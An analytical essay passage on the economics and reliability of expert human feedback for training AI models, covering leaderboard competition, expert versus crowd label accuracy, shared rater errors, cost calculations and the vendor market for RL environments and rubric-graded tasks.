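The 52% is hard to interpret. If every vote was a choice between two answers, with no ties, coin flips would have matched Surge's reviewers about as often as the voters did. But careful judges would also disagree often if many of the paired answers were nearly equal in quality. Surge sells expert evaluation as an alternative to this kind of voting, so it has a commercial reason to find the votes worthless.

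Developers seem to have cared about the rankings anyway. Chen said on Lenny's Podcast that business customers ask sales teams why they should buy a model that is only fifth on the leaderboard. He also said that researchers at AI labs had told Surge they would be promoted only if their models moved up it, even though this would probably make the models less accurate. Chen is a critic of the leaderboard and his account is second-hand, but the timing of releases fits it. In November 2024 Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think this is unlikely unless companies were testing several versions at once. A year later, according to Invezz's *OpenAI raises code red* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 became the first model to score above 1500, shortly before OpenAI declared an internal emergency over competition from Google.

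The Decoder reports that LMArena disputes the study's claims. Cohere competes with the companies the study criticises. Singh and colleagues themselves think that large-scale user voting can be valuable if the organisers run it well.

The episode is good evidence that some developers will pursue a signal they distrust when customers reward them for it. It's weaker evidence about expert data, because customers can see a leaderboard position but not a physician's choice between two answers in a training run. That choice helps a developer only if it makes the finished model better, or at least makes it look better to buyers. The argument therefore extends to expert data only if customers can't judge specialist work either. A small business that can't tell a sound contract from a polished but flawed one might reward polish, much as LMArena's voters did.

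Competition may also reward developers that ignore the leaderboards. Chen said that some labs do this and care only about real tasks, and he singled out Anthropic as principled about it. He thinks Anthropic's choice of data is a big part of why its Claude models were ahead in coding for so long. Anthropic is a customer of his company, Surge, so this claim is partly an advertisement.

### How much reliability a useful signal needs

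To improve a model, a signal only has to be right slightly more often than it is wrong. Suppose each expert picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. A single judgment is weak evidence, but if 101 experts judged the same pair independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A reward model gets a similar benefit by learning from thousands of related comparisons. A developer could therefore improve a model by buying judgments that nobody would trust individually.

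This works only if the experts' mistakes are independent. If they all overrate confident prose, more comparisons reinforce that mistake in the model. Without a way to check the answers, a developer can't easily tell whether the errors in its data are independent or shared.

The theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimisation mainly to scores that can't reliably separate excellent answers from those just below them. This gives developers a good reason to want fine distinctions among the best answers, which experts are well placed to make. But it also means that getting those distinctions wrong will make the product worse. Several of the researchers worked at the vendor Scale AI.

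So competition also pushes developers toward reliability, at least for errors that customers eventually notice. If a model recommends the wrong antibiotic and patients bleed, hospitals will stop using it. The view is most convincing for errors that neither the developer nor the customer can detect, such as a subtly bad legal strategy in a case that settles anyway. It is unclear how much expert data concerns such work.

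### Whether growth supports the view

A developer that didn't care about reliability could already get fine signals very cheaply from its own users. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI kept training on their choices after some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This supports the view, but it also makes spending on experts harder to explain. A company with millions of free comparisons a day has little reason to pay for a lawyer's time unless it expects the lawyer's judgment to be better in some way, though it may never have checked whether that is true.

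Growth in spending is what the view predicts, but plenty of other explanations predict it too:

| Other explanation for the growth | What else it would lead one to expect |
|---|---|
| Developers want judgments they can rely on | Much of the money pays for second opinions and checks |
| Developers are buying tasks with checkable answers | Experts write the tasks and solutions, and programs do the grading |
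| Models have outgrown cheap raters | Hourly pay rises, but the judgments are no finer than before |
| Better models learn more from each judgment | Developers buy fewer judgments and spend much more on each |
| Developers are adding professions | Spending spreads to new fields without more detail in the old ones |
| Developers copy their rivals | Orders follow competitors' purchases more closely than test results |
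| AI budgets are rising in general | Data keeps a roughly constant share of total spending |

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on how to supervise powerful models with limited human attention, raises the possibility that better models learn more from each judgment. If they do, a developer might pay a specialist to spend a whole day on one answer because careful work has become a better use of money than a thousand quick ratings. Total spending could then rise for years without developers caring any less about reliability.

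With this many alternative explanations, growth is only weak evidence for the view. Suppose rapid growth was 95% likely if the view is right and 85% likely if it is wrong. Someone who first gave the view a 50% chance should then give it about 53%.

Individual purchasing decisions would be better evidence. It would count heavily against the view if developers regularly turned down fine-grained data because they couldn't validate it. A developer might find that two physicians gave the same answers very different marks out of 100, and go back to buying pass or fail judgments. It might cut a 30-item rubric to the ten items on which experts agreed, or cancel an order in a field where nobody could say who was right. If developers saw the same disagreements and ordered more of the same data, the view would look much stronger.

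One early case is weak evidence against this view. Anthropic's researchers ignored how strongly people had marked their preferences, even though they had already paid for this finer signal. But they may have just wanted a model that was easier to fit, and the industry has since moved toward finer signals by using long rubrics.

Vendors do some validation of their own. Chen says that Surge trains models on its workers' output to see whether performance improves. This tests the data as a whole, so a batch can pass even if many of its judgments are wrong. A developer could buy only data that passed and still train its model on distinctions that nobody had confirmed.

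## The view that developers are paying for reliability

A developer with millions of free comparisons from its own users may still have good reason to pay a lawyer, because the lawyer is right more often. On this view, developers pay more for experts because they care a great deal about whether they can trust a judgment.

Suppose a small supplier asks a model to draft a contract and gets two versions. Both limit the supplier's liability to one year's fees. In one version, a later clause makes the supplier cover any loss from a data breach "notwithstanding any other provision", so the limit no longer applies to the accident most likely to bankrupt the company. Both versions read well, so someone without legal training would probably choose on tone or layout, while a commercial lawyer would look for that clause. Mathematical proofs pose the same problem, because a proof that divides by a quantity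 that could be zero can read as smoothly as a correct one.

### The case made by vendors and researchers

Vendors were selling reliability before ChatGPT existed. In *Surge*, his founding pitch, Chen (2020) offered customers a "labeling workforce you can trust". Surge AI's *The AI Bottleneck*, written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known model, claims that sophisticated judgment "can't be boosted from majority votes on low-skill workers". Its example is a tweet full of affectionate swearing, which a typical labeller marks as toxic because of the swear words. Five typical labellers would probably all make the same mistake. In *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, a set of transcript notes, Chen calls it "completely wrong" to think that simply putting more people on a problem produces good data.

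Mercor's Brendan Foody makes a related argument in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler. He says that in many areas of law nobody has written down the right approach, so a model can learn it only from people who know it. He gives a different reason for paying poets $150 an hour, which is that a poet teaches the model once and the model uses the lesson with billions of users. That scale explains how a developer can afford the poet, but it also means a wrong lesson would reach just as many people.

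Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* states that once models reach their limits, "progress depends on data quality". In February 2026 Mercor announced that a model trained on its data had ranked first in corporate law on Mercor's own benchmark, which probably favours models trained on Mercor's data. micro1 (2025) says its experts notice contextual errors and gaps in judgment that models often overlook. All these claims come from sellers, and testing them requires comparing experts with cheaper raters.

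Some researchers without data to sell hold a similar view. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a 2025 paper, concludes from earlier studies that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. If so, a developer would gain little from buying more cheap labels.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia offer a weaker argument in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models, and they take this as a sign that specialists' data is valuable. This argument assumes that spending reveals value, which is the point in dispute.

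### Experts and non-experts compared

Wang and colleagues released a dataset that is more useful than that argument. It contains 40,476 preference comparisons, each judged by three to five people. Scale AI recruited people with relevant degrees for the science and mathematics questions and people with software engineering experience for the coding questions. The general questions had no such requirement. The researchers trained separate reward models on each part, all from the same language model, and tested how often each identified the better of two answers.

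| Training data | Comparisons | Score on RM-Bench | Score on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, no specialist requirement | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics, relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Coding, software engineering experience | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The science specialists' data did about as well as the general data with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. More accurate labels could explain this, but the two groups judged different questions, and a quarter of the general data might have done just as well. More surprisingly, on JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained on engineers' judgments scored 54.8%, below the 59.5% of the one trained on general data. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while the test measures only whether the code is correct.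 If they are right, the engineers' accuracy was of limited use because they were asked to judge the wrong things.

Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a chatbot. Its score on Arena Hard, a test built from difficult user questions, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on the combined general, science and coding data, and to 80.7 with an earlier Nvidia reward model. The newer reward model drew on specialists, but it also had far more data and a newer starting model, so nobody can say how much of the 6.3-point difference came from expertise.

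*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, in which crowdworkers, students and an expert labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, labellers marked what the reviewer was judging, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being judged. Three crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, and three students labelled each sentence. The expert was one doctoral student, who corrected an existing set of labels. The researchers trained the same models on each group's labels and tested them on 924 other sentences labelled by two experts.

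| Source of training labels | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| A language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

These scores, out of 100, are for a fine-tuned Llama model and penalise both missed and invented labels. The expert's advantage over the crowd was under one point on the easier task and six on the harder one, where it reached almost 13 with an older type of model. Part of the advantage may come from knowing the laboratory's conventions about where a phrase begins and ends, since experts also labelled the test sentences. Restaurant reviews are also very different from contracts, but if the gap widens this much when people have to mark a few words, it could be far larger in law or medicine.

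On some ordinary tasks, a crowd's majority vote works nearly as well as an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a specialist labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The specialist agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. A buyer could save money by sending a specialist only the items that split the crowd.

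*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of label accuracy on reinforcement learning. The researchers studied MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that ask a model to calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the original answers. The researchers had a newer model recalculate each answer five times and kept the result if at least four attempts agreed. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. The new answers matched the physicians' 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the old ones. Because these were the most disputed cases, the old answers were more accurate overall than the 20% suggests, but the researchers estimate that at least 27% of the test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate.

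They then trained one model on the old answers and one on the new, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the new answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on questions that physicians had answered. This is strong evidence that accurate labels are worth paying for, but weaker evidence for paying physicians to produce them, because a language model did nearly all the relabelling and the physicians checked a small sample.

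*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more of its physicians' time. Clinicians corrected rubrics that a language model had drafted for 7,034 medical examples, and the resulting model scored 33.4% on the hard portion of HealthBench, above much larger models such as OpenAI's o3. The study had no control in which people without medical training made the corrections, so it's hard to know how much the clinicians added.

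### How many non-experts an expert replaces

A simple calculation helps explain why experts matter so much more on some tasks than on others. Suppose each label is right with probability p, and people's mistakes are independent. Count a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Each label then adds 2p − 1 to the total on average, with a variance of 4p(1 − p). As labels accumulate, the right answer's average lead grows in proportion to their number n, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n. For the lead to be z times the scatter, a developer needs

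n = z² × 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²

Setting z to 2 makes the majority right about 98% of the time. For any z, the number of labels needed is proportional to the rest of the formula, which is about 10.1 at p = 0.65 and about 1.8 at p = 0.80. One expert who is right 80% of the time therefore replaces about 5.7 non-experts who are right 65% of the time.

If experts and non-experts take the same time per label, an expert at $90 an hour is a slightly worse buy than 5.7 non-experts at $15 an hour each, who together cost about $85 an hour. The table shows the cost of settling one comparison with 98% confidence if each label takes six minutes.

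| Who labels | Chance that one label is right | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts at $15 an hour | 0.55 | 396 | $594 |
| Non-experts at $15 an hour | 0.60 | 96 | $144 |
| Non-experts at $15 an hour | 0.65 | 40 | $61 |
| Non-experts at $15 an hour | 0.70 | 21 | $32 |
| Experts at $90 an hour | 0.80 | 7 | $64 |

Non-experts' votes cost the same in total as experts' when non-experts are right just under 65% of the time. They cost half as much if non-experts are right 70% of the time, and more than nine times as much if they are right 55% of the time. A lawyer who spots the bad clause in half the time it takes a layperson to read the contract would also cost much less than the table shows.

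An accuracy of about 65% is a plausible guess for everyday chatbot answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The existing labels contain mistakes too, so this agreement rate isn't the same as accuracy. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, it would imply an accuracy of about 67%. For contracts or proofs, where a layperson can't see the flaw, accuracy could easily be close to 50%.

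The factor 2p − 1 also matters when a developer trains on the labels without taking a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction subtracts the expected effect of wrong labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of labels that are wrong, so the divisor equals 2p − 1. If 35% of labels are wrong, dividing by 0.3 more than triples the remaining random noise. At 50%, the divisor is zero and the model can learn nothing from the labels.

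### Mistakes that votes can't remove

The formula assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. When they aren't, the case for experts is much stronger. For example, raters might be right 65% of the time overall because they are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the comparisons and only 20% of the time on the rest, where something misleads most of them. Adding votes brings the majority close to 100% accuracy on the easier comparisons but close to zero on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy levels off at about 75%. A single expert who is right 80% of the time does better than any number of these raters, whatever their votes cost.

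Training experiments show that shared errors can do much more damage than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed some of the labels in a preference dataset. With standard direct preference optimisation, reversing 40% at random reduced the trained model's accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%. When the reversals depended on the length of the answers, as they might if raters shared a taste for long ones, reversing only 10% reduced it to 51.7%, barely better than chance. The experiment used a small model and a crude form of bias, and the damage didn't grow steadily as more labels were reversed, but shared errors were clearly worse than random ones at every rate tested.

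Tired or hurried raters could introduce errors of this kind. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), if these raters consistently favour certain wording, the reward model is likely to learn to treat that wording as a sign of quality, and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reliably help.

Some habits that raters share are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded preferences and found that a consistent shift in the ratings had almost no effect on accuracy. If everyone is equally generous with high marks, the order of the answers may stay the same. Random errors lowered scores most on reasoning and difficult conversation, while scores on safety questions fell little even with a lot of noise. This suggests that developers need the most accurate raters for hard distinctions and can rely on cheaper ones to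 recognise dangerous answers, at least when the danger is obvious.

Lay readers seem to share some leanings that experts lack. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes, compete with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 lay readers then compared the results without knowing which were human. When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers preferred the human text 82.7% of the time, while the lay readers consistently preferred the AI text. A majority vote would amplify even a slight leaning. If each lay reader had, say, a 45% chance of choosing the human text, the majority of a panel of 101 would choose it only about one time in six. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found the same split with 516 general readers, who agreed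 with each other barely more than chance would predict but still leaned towards AI text overall.

It is much less clear that the lay readers were wrong. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained the models on the authors' complete works, the expert writers also came to prefer the AI text, choosing it 62% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates cases where raters' choices are evidence about some independent fact from cases where raters stand in for the developer or have the authority to decide what the model should do. Expertise improves accuracy only when there is such a fact. Foody concedes in Conversations with Tyler that chatbot users and the top 1% of poetry experts sometimes want different things, and that the AI labs have to strike the balance. A developer that hires poets may therefore be buying a particular taste rather than reliability.

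Lay ratings can be misleading even for medical answers, which can be checked against facts. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate the same answers. For ChatGPT, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. For Gemini, laypeople trusted answers more when physicians thought they were accurate. With so few raters, these results are only suggestive, but training ChatGPT on the laypeople's clarity ratings might have made it less accurate.

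### The cost of fine distinctions

Reliability gets much more expensive as the difference between answers shrinks. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better of two answers 88% of the time when their scores differ by 2, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. To be about 98% sure which answer is better, a developer would need roughly 3 labels for the wide gap and 400 for the narrow one. At $9 per expert label, that is about $26 against $3,600. For small gaps, halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost.

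Expertise can help by widening the gap a rater sees. A layperson might see a difference of 0.2 between the two draft contracts where a lawyer sees a difference of 2. One lawyer would then do the work of almost 140 laypeople for six times the hourly pay. This is the vendors' most convincing argument, and it applies when an answer contains a real flaw that training allows someone to see.

It doesn't apply when the lawyer also finds the answers nearly equal. With five labels per comparison, the most that Wang and colleagues required, the majority would be right about 99% of the time at a gap of 2 and 59% at a gap of 0.2. A reward model can pool labels from many related comparisons, but as the gap shrinks, the total number it needs still grows in roughly the same way. So a developer that wanted both very fine and very reliable judgments would have to buy a large number of labels for each small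 distinction, or get them from people who see a larger difference between the answers.

Mistakes also seem to do the most harm in close comparisons. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset, choosing either the pairs with the clearest differences or the closest ones. Reversing the clear pairs changed which answer a small reward model preferred in 23% of cases, and reversing the close ones changed it in 40%. People may not hold firm views on close pairs. In another experiment, Wu asked participants to choose an answer and explain their choice, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy. Wu didn't test experts, so a physician judging a diagnosis might do better.

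Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer costs almost nothing extra, but collecting several simple judgments of the same comparison may give developers a more useful measure of strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset in which each comparison had four labels from people with different levels of expertise. Training a reward model to treat agreement among the four labels as a measure of preference strength improved its score on a standard test by 3.0 percentage points. Using the raters' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

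### What the premium implies

Developers who wanted only reliability could get some of it more cheaply. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates each rater's reliability from the labels alone and gives less weight to unreliable raters. The method treats bad labels as random guesses, so it should work well against carelessness. It could backfire when many raters make the same mistake, because they would look reliable and the one expert who didn't make it would look unreliable.

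Better instructions can fix some shared mistakes. In the restaurant study by Donhauser and colleagues, two students marked every topic a review didn't mention as neutral instead of leaving it blank. Two people with the same misunderstanding would outvote a third who had read the instructions correctly. The researchers responded by adding a warning to the crowdworkers' screen, which cost far less than hiring experts.

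Developers can also reserve experts for difficult cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts gave feedback only on cases where several language models disagreed, and the models used that feedback to revise their labelling instructions. The revised instructions outperformed a set written by experts. However, the method depends on the models disagreeing, so if they all miss the same flaw in a contract, no lawyer is asked about it.

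A large premium for expert judgment therefore clearly makes sense only when non-experts are close to guessing or share mistakes that experts don't make. Developers who pay the premium presumably believe this describes their data, and for law and medicine they may well be right. But some of the premium pays for the ability to write tasks rather than for accurate judging. Someone without medical training can't write a realistic clinical task, no matter how many others vote on it.

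The premium also doesn't rule out that experts share mistakes of their own. If physicians are all wrong in the same way on 10% of comparisons, asking more physicians about those comparisons won't correct the errors.

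## The view that the money has moved to tasks with checkable answers

Mistakes that experts share do less damage when developers don't ask them which answer they prefer. When a program tests code, the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste for confident prose. On this view, "preference data" is an outdated name for what developers buy, because experts now build tasks, write reference answers and design tests, and a program or another model scores the attempts.

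In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a mid-2026 Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody says that when AI developers replaced crowd workers with specialists, they also changed the work from comparing answers to building tests and training tasks. More recently, he says, they added copies of the software that professionals use.

Barber and Denain describe one environment that copies a Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. The task is to find the five-year compound growth rate of several companies. An analyst might work out in advance that a company whose revenue rose from $200 million to $322 million grew by 10% a year, and save that figure. The grader then compares the model's answer with the saved one, so no one has to judge whether the answer is good.

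The analyst can still get the figure wrong, and the grader will then fail every correct attempt. This happened often in the medical benchmark that Ye and colleagues corrected. But another analyst can redo the calculation and find the error, which is much harder to do with a preference.

Strictly, an answer is checkable if a program can score it by running a test or comparing it with a saved result, without a person or a language model judging its quality. Much of the disagreement about whether the money has moved to tasks with checkable answers comes from people using "verifiable" more loosely.

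### What developers buy and what it costs

In interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026, an employee of a startup that builds RL environments said customers wanted environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for testing. Developers also use the environments to collect successful attempts, which they then train on directly as example answers.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), published the same month, Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire programmers overseas to copy sites such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without placing real orders.

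| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| One contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in one account, often over $1 million a quarter in another | Barber and Denain |

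OpenAI has bought hundreds of simulated websites, according to Kourabi and Patel. At about $20,000 each, even 500 would cost only about $10 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models. The tasks cost more, because a single copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of them, and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $300,000. So most of the money probably still pays for people who know the work, even when software does the scoring.

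Prices also depend on exclusivity. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A task that costs $2,000 in an exclusive deal might cost $400 to $500 if the vendor can also sell it to others. Foody said Mercor had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in datasets to sell to several customers, mainly newer labs that can't each afford to build their own.

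Maths and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Demand for maths tasks may now be shrinking, since one founder found that maths skills transfer less well to other work. Coding remains in heavy demand, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups just for their private code. The fastest growth seems to be in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Interviewees also expected longer tasks that run across several programs.

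The largest reported sum comes from The Information, which wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. No later figure confirms that Anthropic spent this much. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments combined in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. The 2025 figure is closer to Hovde's estimate of roughly $1 billion a year per leading lab than to the $2 billion implied by the larger market estimate.

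### Why a single task might be worth thousands of dollars

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Their argument, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), starts from the cost of the computing that a model uses while it practises:

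1. Each attempt at a task produces about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes.
2. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, as DeepSeek's R1 model did in training. That makes 32 million tokens.
3. At $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task.
4. A developer uses each task about five times, in experiments and in final training runs, so the lifetime cost is $2,400.

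A developer that spends $2,400 on computing for a task has little reason to economise on the task itself. Erdil and colleagues compare buying cheap tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. Replacing a $100 task with a $1,000 one raises the total from $2,500 to $3,400, or 36%, so the expensive task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If the computing cost only $100, the total would rise from $200 to $1,100, and the model would have to learn five and a half times as much.

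The same reasoning supports spending on reliability, because two hours of a second expert's time at $90 an hour would add only about 5% to the $3,400.

Each number in the calculation is open to question. Erdil and colleagues were seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt and reached 500,000 by assuming fivefold growth within a year. They used $15 because xAI charged customers that price for its Grok 4 model and could have sold the same computing at that price. But a company with spare capacity would give up less than $15 by using that capacity for training.

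The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated spending on an average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He pointed out that many training tasks are short and that prices to customers could easily be three times what the computing costs. He also expected developers to spend only about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing to train with them, because they can buy more computing much faster than they can organise more experts. He thought the gap was narrower for the hardest software tasks.

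The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Computing per task, one run | Over five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| Computing at a third of the customer price | $160 | $800 |
| Both of these changes | $32 | $160 |
| Two million tokens per attempt, at a third of the customer price | $640 | $3,200 |

Foody's talk describes a training run that allows a rough check of the original $480 per task. Mercor used about $500,000 of computing to train an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks, or about $278 per task. That is a little over half the original figure, though a frontier developer would be training a different model and might make more attempts at each task.

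Prices have moved towards the prediction but haven't clearly reached it. In mid-2026, Foody gave $2,000 as an example of what a customer might pay for a complex legal task, and said some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such order would cost $100 million, and two would exceed Mercor's June revenue of about $167 million. So either most of its tasks cost much less or orders that large are rare.

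Labour alone can explain a $2,000 price. In another of Foody's examples, a task takes ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, so Mercor pays the expert $1,500. With a gross margin of a third, the price would be $2,250. The computing argument explains why a developer might accept that price, but not how much developers should spend on tasks for each dollar of computing. Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on the two will rise in proportion, which could happen at Greenblatt's ratio of one to ten or at one to one.

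All three also sell such tasks, so they have an interest in high prices. Greenblatt is a more independent source who also considers the product important. In *trust me bro just one more rl scale up* (2025), he attributes a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better RL environments, although he doubts that further improvements will speed up the trend.

### Why vendors started selling environments

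The older data vendors have moved into RL environments to meet the demand. Surge AI created a separate internal organisation for them in 2025, according to Dataconomy, and Handshake and Turing also sell them. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it.

Mercor expanded further into the business through acquisitions. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) describes as a maker of training data, benchmarks and RL environments. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to Salesforce. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. Neither company disclosed the price. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after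 founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round a few months earlier, largely with an acquisition in mind.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led that round. In *Investing in Deeptune*, its partners Mascorro and Casado (2026) called environments a shift away from "static, human-annotated datasets". Human experts still have a role in the division of labour that Foody (2026) describes in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*. Deeptune supplies the software, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and the "verifiers", his word for whatever decides whether the model succeeded. In his talk he said that a verifier can be a unit test (a small program that checks code) or a rubric. So the sale of an environment doesn't show that its tasks' answers are checkable in the strict sense.

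Investors continued to fund the specialists later in the year. In July, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from backers who included people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a startup that simulates whole jobs, had raised $16 million. Together with Deeptune's round, that comes to $99 million. Mercor raised $750 million in November, and Riley reports that the company will use some of it to build more environments. Investors still seem to value access to experts far more highly than the simulated software.

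Developers also build environments themselves. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" by early 2026, partly because developers wanted to avoid vendors' margins and keep their training plans secret. Other environments come from partnerships with software companies, which know their own products best. Vendors' revenue excludes some of this work, so it may understate the shift towards environments.

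### Work that a program can't check

Verifier's law, a rule from the AI researcher Jason Wei, helps explain why maths and coding came first. It states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* lists the properties that Wei thinks matter: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast and works on many solutions at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

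A legal memo does poorly on these criteria. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether it should recommend settling, and the client may not learn who was right for years, if ever. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that it supports the memo's argument.

Rubrics let developers train on such work anyway. Gunjal and colleagues designed their method to extend reinforcement learning beyond answers that a program can check. They score an answer much as in the warfarin example, by the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns. If a rubric has one criterion and a program decides whether the answer meets it, the score is pass or fail, so programmed checks are, at least mathematically, a special case of rubrics. They differ in who chooses the criteria and who decides whether an answer meets them.

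One of the medical examples in their dataset requires judgment as well as a formula. A 65-kilogram man has severe acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. But correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him, so the reference answer is to start with about 150.

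The rubric awards five points for applying the formula, which gives 780, and five for recommending about 150. A program could look for either number, but only the 780 follows from arithmetic. The 150 is a judgment about how cautious to be, and a physician who preferred a different starting dose would lose those points. Another four points go to answers that explain why the patient should get only part of the full amount at first, and the language model that does the grading has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

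Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write rubrics from reference answers, so in many cases no physician wrote the criteria, and judgment entered through the answers instead. When the researchers replaced these rubrics with one generic checklist for every question, the trained model did worse, because general criteria such as "contains correct information" miss what matters in a particular case. In another test, a model trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% when the rubrics also included less important ones. The model seems to have learned partly from these less important criteria, which are also the ones a program would struggle to check.

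Mercor's legal environments work similarly. Lawyers from large firms outline a scenario based on a real project, including the emails and files a legal team would have, and AI tools help fill it in. In one task, the model must compare two companies' maximum liability under a law on oil and petroleum. The answer may come down to two figures that a program could check against saved ones, but a lawyer first has to decide which clauses and limits apply. After Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on its 1,800 tasks, the model's corporate law score on Mercor's own benchmark rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model evidently learned to satisfy lawyers' rubrics, and it also did better on other professional tests, including one from OpenAI.

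Foody said that in most fields only people can measure what a model can't yet do. His exceptions were maths and some coding and cybersecurity, where one AI system can attack and another defend. He said that if a developer asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to write criteria for its own mistakes, it might get half of them wrong. But Foody sells human-written criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues got similar results with criteria written by a model that had reference answers.

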